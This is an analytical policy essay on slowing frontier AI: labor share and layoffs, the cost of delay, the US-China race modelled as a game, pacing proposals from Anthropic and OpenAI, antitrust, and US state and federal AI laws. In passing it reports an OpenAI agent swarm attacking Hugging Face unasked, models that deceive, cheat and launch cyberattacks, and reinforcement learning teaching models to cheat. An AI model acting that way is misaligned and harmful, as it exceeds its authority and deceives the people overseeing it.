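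According to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026), the combined income of American workers has fallen below half of gross domestic product, the total value of what the country produces, for the first time since 1929.

The official labor share of the business sector, a different measure, counts part of what self-employed people earn as pay. It fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. In *A new low for American workers* (2026), Crosby notes that this was the lowest figure since the series began in 1947, and that corporate profits rose 9 percent in the same quarter.

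AI cannot have caused most of the decline in labor's share of national income. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, puts that share at 66.2 percent in late 1960, 63.9 percent in early 2000, and mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. About 7 to 10 of the 11 points lost since 2000 were therefore gone more than a decade before ChatGPT appeared. Sunil (2026), in *US workers’ share of GDP falls to record low*, names globalization, weaker unions, and automation in general as causes. AI may have contributed to the latest fall, but these totals don't measure how much.

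Workers' pay can rise even as their share of total income falls, if the total grows fast enough. Newsroom America reports that in the latest quarter, unit labor costs, the pay that goes into each unit of output, fell at an annual rate of 0.7 percent while output per hour rose at a rate of 3.6 percent. Hourly pay therefore rose at a rate of about 2.9 percent (1.036 × 0.993). Output per hour is adjusted for inflation but this pay figure is not, so workers' purchasing power rose by less than 2.9 percent if prices rose at all. One quarter doesn't establish a trend, but this one fits the longer decline in labor's share.

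In Paris, Vance called AI "on par with the invention of the steam engine" (Adamson and Madhani, *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*, 2025). That comparison is not entirely reassuring either. Steam power eventually made workers far richer, but many economic historians think that British wages first lagged well behind output for decades. The second premise is therefore much more likely to hold over a century than over one person's career.

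### Are workers losing their jobs?

Workers who lose their jobs don't benefit from higher pay, at least until they find new jobs. Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs, counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with 1.6 million layoffs nationwide in September 2026.

As Lichtenberg explains, the count includes only announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI. It excludes jobs lost when a company stops hiring or doesn't replace people who leave. Goldman used its own model to try to capture the net effect, and as of June it put the loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries.

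The count could also be too high, because executives may prefer to blame AI for layoffs caused by weak sales. Employers attributed 38,579 job cuts to AI in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. AI did not become less capable over the summer, so the drop suggests that the reasons employers give can vary widely. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, warns against blaming automation alone, since there is still little evidence that AI has made workplaces more productive. He cites a report by the analytics company ActivTrak in which people who used AI worked 90 minutes longer each day than people who didn't. Busy people may be more likely to use AI, but people who get more done by working longer have not necessarily raised their output per hour.

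Goldman also estimates that construction employment connected to data centers is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend. These jobs come from building the infrastructure for AI, not from using AI to work faster, and they end when the buildings are finished. A limit on training new frontier models could eliminate some of them, which is an argument for faster development separate from Vance's.

The mass layoffs some people expected in 2026 did not happen. In *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026), Lichtenberg reports that employers laid off about 1 percent of their workers a month, a historically low rate, but also hired few people. Dario Amodei had predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. He has since stressed that when AI does 90 percent of a job, people may all move to the remaining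 10 percent.

Even so, the losses may be larger for some groups than the totals suggest. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Stanford study that found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that among people who have already lost jobs, workers aged 35 and over are suffering the most, with job searches lasting about five weeks longer.

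Goldman expects job losses from AI to be worse in the next recession. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Briggs estimated AI could eventually displace up to that share of workers. Employers have tended to make such cuts during downturns. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover. As the lump-of-labor reply would predict, most people who would once have taken those jobs found other kinds of work, but this did little to help clerks who lost their jobs in 2008.

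The small number of layoffs is good news for workers, but it weakens the argument against delay. If AI has changed few jobs so far, one likely reason is that it has not yet raised productivity much. If so, workers would have lost little from a delay up to now, and accelerationists have to rely mainly on future gains.

### Which rules would delay which gains?

The third premise lumps existing and future models together as "AI", which regulation either delays or leaves alone. Most workers who use AI today use models that companies have already released, and a limit on training new frontier models would not take those away. By the Census Bureau's count, three-quarters of American workplaces had not yet adopted any AI, and they could still do so during a pause. Companies could even use the chips they would otherwise need for training to serve more customers.

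Companies are often slow to use existing models out of habit. Hanania lists eight reasons why a manager might keep employees whose reports AI could write, beginning with the pleasure of having people to boss around. He thinks such "sticky norms" limit how efficient an economy can become. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to change office work as cranes changed construction, with people doing less of the work themselves and more checking and supervision. If either is right, companies need time to reorganize, whether or not a better model comes out next year.

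Rules on how employers may use AI can hold back technology that already exists. A law requiring a person to review every decision by hiring software, for example, would make that software slower or more expensive to use. In Paris, Vance gave the example of the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, which he said burdened small firms with endless compliance costs and led some to block European users. The GDPR is a reasonable example of a rule that keeps existing technology from people, but it has nothing to do with extinction. The rules most likely to hold back productivity in the next few years come mainly from people worried about privacy, discrimination or jobs, while most of the people accelerationists call doomers want rules for models that don't exist yet.

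New models do matter to workers. The ten developers who took part in both METR trials were probably slower with AI in early 2025 and faster with it by the end of the year. METR's data cannot separate the effect of better models from the effects of practice and of better software built around the models. But if better models were responsible for much of the change, those developers would have missed a real gain had a pause begun in the spring of 2025. Workers also lose more the longer a pause lasts, because companies gradually run out of new ways to use the old models.

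Milder rules would cost workers less. A disclosure rule might not delay new models if companies do the paperwork during their own testing, and a 90-day review would delay each model by up to 90 days. Vance did not distinguish between such rules in Paris and spoke only of "excessive" regulation, which almost everyone opposes.

### What a year's delay would cost

An example with illustrative numbers can show how the cost of delay compares with the risk. Suppose output per hour would grow by 1.5 percent a year without AI and 2.5 percent with it, people work the same hours either way, and a rule delays the entire gain by one year.

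With the delay, output at the end of the first year is 1.015 times its starting level instead of 1.025 times. After that, it grows by 2.5 percent a year with or without the delay, so output in every later year is about 1 percent lower than it would have been (1.015 ÷ 1.025 ≈ 0.99).

Now suppose that AI might cause a catastrophe that ends all later output, and that the delay makes this less likely. A certain loss of 1 percent of output is equal, on average, to a 1 percent chance of losing all of it. The delay therefore breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about one percentage point. If it lowers the probability by more, the delay is worthwhile even for someone who cares only about output.

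The result depends on the assumptions:

- If AI raised growth to 5 percent instead of 2.5, a year's delay would cost about 3.3 percent of later output, and it would have to remove about 3.3 points of risk.
- If a training pause left existing models free to supply half of the extra growth during that year, the cost would fall to about 0.5 percent.
- A review that held back the whole gain for 90 days would cost about 0.24 percent.
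- If AI raised growth for only ten years, whenever those years began, the delayed economy would eventually catch up completely. The loss would then be temporary and the break-even point much lower.

The example also measures output, not workers' pay. If workers' share of output stayed the same, the delay would cost them about 1 percent of their later pay. If AI reduced that share from 53 to 52 percent, they would lose 1.9 percent, nearly twice as much. A delay would postpone this loss too.

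One percentage point is a demanding threshold. It is more than a hundred times the 0.0075-point reduction in risk at which the expected number of lives saved, counting everyone alive, would equal the 600,000 deaths from delay. Someone who accepts the 5 percent median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers would have to believe that a year's delay could remove a fifth of the risk. Evan Hubinger, who puts the risk above 10 percent within a decade, would only have to believe that it could remove a tenth.

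People who agree about the size of the risk could still disagree about what a year's delay would achieve. It could remove a large part of the risk if researchers used the time to find a reliable way to test whether a model will stay under human control. It might remove almost none if companies merely waited and then trained the same models in the same way, and it could add to the risk if less careful developers caught up. A P(doom) estimate does not settle this disagreement, because it measures total risk, not how much of it a given policy would remove. Safety advocates who want a pause should give the public an estimate of that reduction. Accelerationists who dismiss them as doomers assume it is close to zero, without estimating it either.

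## Would slowing AI help rival firms or China?

Whether a delay makes AI safer depends partly on who gets ahead in the meantime. Accelerationists give two answers, often without distinguishing them. One is that safety rules help large AI companies, because start-ups can't afford to comply. The other is that the rules help China, because American law doesn't bind Chinese developers.

A law can avoid one of these problems and still cause the other. A law that exempts small developers spares start-ups but falls entirely on the largest American companies, which are the ones competing with China for the lead.

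### Start-ups and the cost of compliance

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the start-up argument its slogan in July 2024, when they published a "Little Tech agenda" for their firm, a16z. They call start-ups "Little Tech" and consider bad government policy the greatest threat to them. As in Andreessen's story of the bootleggers, the problem is the cost of compliance, much of which is the same whether a company has ten employees or ten thousand.

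The European Union's AI Act requires companies that sell "high-risk" AI, such as hiring software, to have a quality management system. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company starting from nothing would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The upper setup estimate equals about two months of spending for a start-up that spends €2 million a year, but about 17 minutes of spending for a company that spends €10 billion a year.

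Andreessen and Horowitz therefore have a good case against broad rules on AI products. But most people accelerationists call doomers want rules for frontier AI, and those rules usually exempt small developers. California's 2025 frontier law covers only developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which costs on the order of $100 million. Its heaviest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A ten-person company that builds an app on someone else's model has no duties under the law.

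Lawfare notes that Dario Amodei has repeatedly asked for lighter rules for smaller AI companies that are not at the frontier. An executive who wanted safety rules to keep out start-ups would more likely ask for stricter rules for them. But lighter rules for smaller companies do little harm to Anthropic, since its main competitors are also giants.

Size thresholds also have weaknesses. A revenue test can miss a company like Safe Superintelligence, which raised billions of dollars before it had a product. And exempting small developers does not protect small companies that use larger developers' models. Many start-ups use open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because these can be cheaper than paying OpenAI or Anthropic. The developers of the best open-weight models may be large enough to fall under frontier rules. If a law made them liable for whatever strangers did with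 their models, they might stop publishing them, and start-ups would lose a cheap option.

### How far ahead is the United States?

The argument about China depends on how long the American lead is and what sustains it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

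The American lead over China in AI may be growing. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so progress in open-weight models is a rough guide to Chinese progress. Ivanov calculated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that the best open-weight models had recently gained 13.3 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch's trend for the best models of any kind is 16.6 points a year. If both trends continued, open-weight models would fall behind by another 3.3 points each year, or about ten weeks of progress at the frontier (3.3 ÷ 16.6 × 52). But not every open-weight model is Chinese, and a Chinese company could keep its best model private.

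The American lead in computing power looks more secure. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that China was "several years behind" in producing frontier chips in quantity, as SiliconANGLE reported. He was arguing for limits on what American companies sell to China, so this is an interested party's claim rather than a measurement. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarizes Epoch's finding that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors. He also mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. At about $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 advanced chips, which suggests both that smugglers can get around export controls and that China doesn't have enough chips of its own.

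An American lead of a few months is a strong reason not to stop for two years while China continues, but a weak reason to reject a delay of two weeks or even three months, which would use up only part of the lead. A delay may also shrink the lead by less than its own length. Chinese developers learn from American ones by studying their published methods and training on their models' answers, so they would have less to copy if American developers slowed down.

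The best argument for urgency is that progress is speeding up. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation of AI. If he is right, developers gain more in a month than they used to, and a country that automated AI research first could pull far ahead of one that was only months behind.

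America's lead over China depends on chip exports as well as on how fast American companies move. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which are more powerful than earlier rules had allowed, to approved customers in China. Supporters say such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. But people who think the lead is too fragile for a 90-day delay should explain why it is safe to sell China the chips it is short of.

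### How quickly a capability becomes cheap

Being first matters less if others can soon afford the same capability. Epoch found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has been falling about 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). If car prices fell at that rate, a $50,000 car would cost $296 after two years.

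Their example is a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The cost fell more than 700-fold, much more than the average rate of 13-fold a year would predict, which is about 47-fold in 18 months.

A country that reaches a capability a year late can therefore use it for a small fraction of the original price, so a short delay does less harm. The same fall in price means that a capability that helps criminals won't stay with a few careful organizations for long, and slowing frontier development gives everyone else only limited time to prepare.

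Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks the trend favors the leading companies. Their newest models are more capable and cheaper to run at any given level of performance, so he considers open models less of a threat than they appear. This gives the leading companies a commercial reason to keep developing new models. However, Epoch measured the cost of using models, not of training them, and a cap on the most capable models could still let companies make existing abilities cheaper.

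### The race as a game

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps separate disagreements about China from disagreements about risk. In a simple model, two countries or two companies each choose whether to pace their AI development or race. The table shows what one side gets for each combination of choices, and higher numbers are better.

| One side's choice | If the other side paces | If the other side races |
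|---|---|---|
| Pace | 3 | 0 |
| Race, with little risk of catastrophe | 4 | 1 |
| Race, with a serious risk of catastrophe | 2 | 1 |

If there is little risk, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other side paces and 1 instead of 0 if the other side races. Both sides therefore race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 by pacing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to pace is worthless unless someone can punish a side that breaks it.

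If the risk of catastrophe cuts a lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2, each side does best by matching the other, since pacing is better when the other side paces (3 versus 2) and racing is better when it races (1 versus 0). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each side's best choice depends on how far it trusts the other to pace. If *q* is the probability that the other side paces, pacing brings 3*q* on average and racing brings 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, so pacing is better when *q* is more than one half.

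The risk of catastrophe needed to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. The game changes when a lone racer's average payoff falls below 3. If a catastrophe counts as 0, no worse than being the only side to slow down, the risk must be above 25 percent (4 × 0.75 = 3). If it counts as −16, the risk only has to be above 5 percent (4 × 0.95 − 16 × 0.05 = 3). Two people with the same P(doom) can therefore disagree about racing if one of them thinks losing to China would be nearly as bad as extinction.

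Someone who dismisses safety advocates as doomers is in effect claiming that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If the danger is imaginary, a side that races alone still gets a payoff of 4, and slowing down is foolish whatever China does.

Taking the danger seriously is not enough to justify pacing alone, however, because a lone pacer also gets a payoff of 0 in the stag hunt. Anthropic made this point about companies in a statement quoted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), saying that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that is missing. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) makes the same argument about countries. That piece is for readers who want slower AI because of its effect on jobs and don't realize how hard a slowdown would be to arrange. In this model, only people who think a race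 between two sides is worse than losing it have a reason to stop alone.

The model is crude because real developers can slow down a little, watch what the others do and adjust. There are also more than two developers, and a catastrophe that one side causes could kill people on the other side.

### Amodei's plan

In the autumn of 2026, executives at Anthropic and OpenAI proposed ways for competitors to slow down together. Amodei was first, with the September essay that Trump rejected within days. He was alarmed by the faster progress and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

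He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier AI company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and they can verify compliance.

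Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well, though he does not want to halt training. In his view, the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study such behavior directly.

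He also says that the United States would keep its lead under coordinated pacing. That lead is about seven months, so the United States would stay ahead after a one-year delay only if China slowed down too or a chip shortage held it back.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines principles for legislation. The most specific is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day version on its own. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

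The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the median results of its model:

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |
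| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

In the same model, the six-week delay to pretraining sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. All these estimates are very uncertain. If they are roughly right, the United States could adopt the longer waiting period alone and keep most of a seven-month lead until AI automated AI research. But much of the lead might be gone by the time AI could do most office work.

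Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks it is far too short. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. Amodei thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei backs the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Lifland and Amodei both accept that China is not many years behind. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely.

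### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's reply

A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be.

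They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word fragment is, on average, the same as in a choice between two equally likely ones. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores a week earlier as "loss", the logarithm of perplexity.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on private computer code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. The next range that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes is 0.68 to 0.70. If these losses use natural logarithms, they correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.1 and 2.

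Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own curve, but he saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss measures a model after pretraining, so it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches the model to solve problems and write code. The Rupture Brief reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. If labs capped only loss, they could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards a model for high scores, so it can also teach the model to cheat.

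Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would get around such a cap. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he separated capability gains that came with lower perplexity from those that did not. At a fixed perplexity, models improved by 6.9 points a year on Epoch's index, about 52 percent of the overall open-weight trend. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which he considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, though that might still be useful.

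A lab could also cheat. As Ivanov points out, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, no matter how capable it is.

### Who would check?

In a stag hunt, each side needs evidence that the other is slowing down too. Altman and Brockman don't say who would check compliance or what the penalty would be for breaking the rules. They say OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". That suggests the company will give up some competitive advantage to be careful, but it gives competitors no way to confirm the next pause. Each lab also measures loss on its own code, so Anthropic's figures and OpenAI's are not comparable.

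Amodei's embedded evaluators would be a better check, because people who work inside a company can see training runs that it hasn't announced. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. David Karpf (2026) writes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's proposals have "the vague shape of a good idea" but don't work when examined closely. He objects that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. This objection applies well to a purely voluntary scheme, but less to Amodei's November outline, which would make evaluators mandatory and let the government block both the release and the internal use of a dangerous model.

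Checking compliance is harder between countries. Inspectors could count chips and monitor data centers' electricity use without learning much about the models inside. To check a limit on perplexity, they would need access to the models and a test that both countries trusted. But a country could keep to a limit on chips and still move quickly. A METR commentator quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) said that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

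### Is it legal for competitors to slow down together?

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. If AI companies agree to improve their products more slowly, customers may get a worse service for the same price. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had made such an agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one.

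AI companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), who are critics of monopoly, also criticized the request, calling it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and suggesting another way to organize safety talks. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate implies.

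Whether slowing AI development protects the leading firms from competition depends on how it is done. A license with a large fixed cost hurts small competitors most. A cap on capability restrains the leaders first, and firms below it can keep improving until they catch up. But a cap would also save the leaders the expense of outdoing one another, and a broad antitrust exemption could let them discuss prices or customers on the pretext of safety. Congress could avoid most of these problems by setting the limits itself, as Amodei now proposes, because companies would then not need to make an agreement among themselves.

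### Would China take part?

As a first step, the United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced during a state visit in September. Amodei praises the White House for this in a footnote to his second essay. The hotline can help each government learn what went wrong on the other side, but it doesn't limit what either of them builds. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published the same month, also calls for shared ways of measuring AI and reporting incidents, led by the United States.

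Lifland would go much further and have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. In terms of the game, the United States would temporarily risk a lone pacer's payoff to raise China's estimate of *q*. That is less reckless than an open-ended pause, provided officials can tell that talks have failed before the United States loses its lead.

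An agreement also requires China to see the danger. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, argues that Americans who worry about AI need to make China "properly scared" too. Game theory supports his argument. If American leaders think they are in a stag hunt but Chinese leaders think they are in a prisoner's dilemma, China will race whatever the United States does, and the best American response is to race too.

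Chinese officials can apply the same reasoning to the United States. When an American president calls the danger from AI a hoax, they have reason to expect the United States to race, which leaves them little reason to slow down, even if they are frightened.

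## Did these framings change what governments did?

A president can call AI risk a hoax and still regulate AI, so rhetoric alone doesn't show what a framing achieved. Three questions help to show whether the "doomer" label or the competition argument changed a particular decision:

- Did opponents of a rule use the framing before the decision?
- Did the person who made the decision then repeat it?
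- Could lobbying, party loyalty or outside events explain the result without it?

A framing probably mattered if the answers are yes, yes and no. An official's repeating it is weak evidence on its own, because officials choose which reasons to give in public. A politician who gives in to a donor will probably talk about innovation or China rather than the donor. Drafts are better evidence where they exist, since they show what changed and when.

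### The veto of SB 1047

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

Opponents used both framings. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, wrote that rules of this kind rested on an illusion of existential risk spread by a few "delusional think-tanks". Andreessen's firm and many start-up founders argued that the threat of lawsuits would drive away small companies and people who publish open models.

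Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, which is close to the opposite of calling the bill's supporters doomers. He repeated part of the competition argument, warning that the bill might curtail innovation, and noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. But his main objection was that the bill covered only the largest models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

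Taken literally, this objection implies a law that covers more companies, which start-ups would have liked even less. A year later, Newsom signed a law that again singled out the largest models, so his concern about size was probably not the whole reason for the veto. Google, Meta and OpenAI had all opposed the bill, as had several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Their lobbying and the industry's importance to the state could explain the veto even if the label had no effect.

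### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort in the Senate, where the moratorium became a condition for receiving some federal broadband money. Supporters of the moratorium, including David Sacks, argued that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies down and help China.

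On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Senators had heard the competition argument for weeks and rejected it. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican whose amendment removed the provision, said that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own protections for children and privacy. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general from both parties had asked Congress to drop the moratorium.

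The margin makes the defeat look more decisive than it was. Blackburn had agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions, then backed out, and by the time of the vote even Cruz supported removing the provision. An earlier vote on the compromise would probably have been much closer.

The "doomer" label was of little use against this coalition because it was hard to apply to the moratorium's most prominent Republican opponents. Safety advocates did lobby against the moratorium, but these Republicans, who included the governor of Arkansas and a senator from Tennessee, talked about children, musicians and the rights of states.

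### Two state laws that passed

California and New York then passed the first American laws aimed specifically at frontier developers. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after vetoing SB 1047, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. The table gives the New York terms that Hochul and the legislature agreed on.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
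| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Essentially the same companies |
| Safety plan | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

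SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers and requires smaller frontier developers to publish some information about each new model. Neither law requires a company to get permission before releasing a model.

Both governors signed despite opponents' framings, but the framings, or the lobbying that came with them, may have changed what the laws contain. SB 53 omits the features of SB 1047 that companies disliked most: the shutdown requirement, the yearly audits and the attorney general's power to sue over the harm a careless developer caused. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of very serious harm. Hochul got the ban removed in negotiations and brought the bill much closer to California's.

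In New York, one argument can be traced through to the result. Companies had complained about a patchwork of state laws to argue that there should be none. When Hochul announced the agreement, she used the same complaint to justify a second state law, which she presented as a "unified benchmark" shared with California.

Other explanations fit California at least as well. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended transparency rules. One of the group's leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, so the industry was no longer close to united. A disclosure law was also cheaper to comply with.

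### The December 2025 executive order

Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025, while Hochul was still negotiating. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them.

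In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic on X of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A draft of the order that leaked in November blamed state laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". It also described the idea behind SB 53, that AI might pose catastrophic risks, as a "purely speculative suspicion". The accusation of regulatory capture was later removed from the order.

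Broadband Breakfast's *Conceptual Redline of Draft AI Executive Order and Final Order* shows that the White House cut both passages and added assurances about children, censorship, copyright and communities before Trump signed the order. A companion piece, *Summary of Differences Between Draft and Final AI Executive Order*, notes that the title changed from "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy" to "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence".

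The near-identical wording is strong evidence that the accusation reached whoever wrote the draft, which is not surprising, since Sacks was the president's adviser on the subject. But the final text kept the main measures against state laws and dropped the insult, so the White House evidently didn't need it to justify them. It cited competition instead, saying that to win the race with America's adversaries, AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

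The order has had some effect. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that officials pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills on AI safety and transparency. In March 2026 the White House also sent Congress more than two dozen recommendations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) notes that the recommendations lacked details on how to turn them into law.

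Illinois still passed its own frontier AI law in 2026. The White House has not been consistent. Semafor reported in May that the administration had told OpenAI it could seek state regulation.

### How Mythos changed the White House's mind

On his first day back in office, Trump scrapped President Biden's 2023 order, which required AI companies to share safety test results with the government. For the first year of his second term, his administration treated China as the main danger and regulation as the main obstacle. Basu describes Anthropic's Mythos model as the first serious challenge to this approach.

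Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said it could do this in every major operating system and web browser. Fortune (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms.

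By early May the White House was discussing a formal government review of new models before release. Platformer called this the administration's "AI doomer moment", since its officials had mocked the idea when Biden's team favored it. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a system like the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, responded on social media that Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers" (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*).

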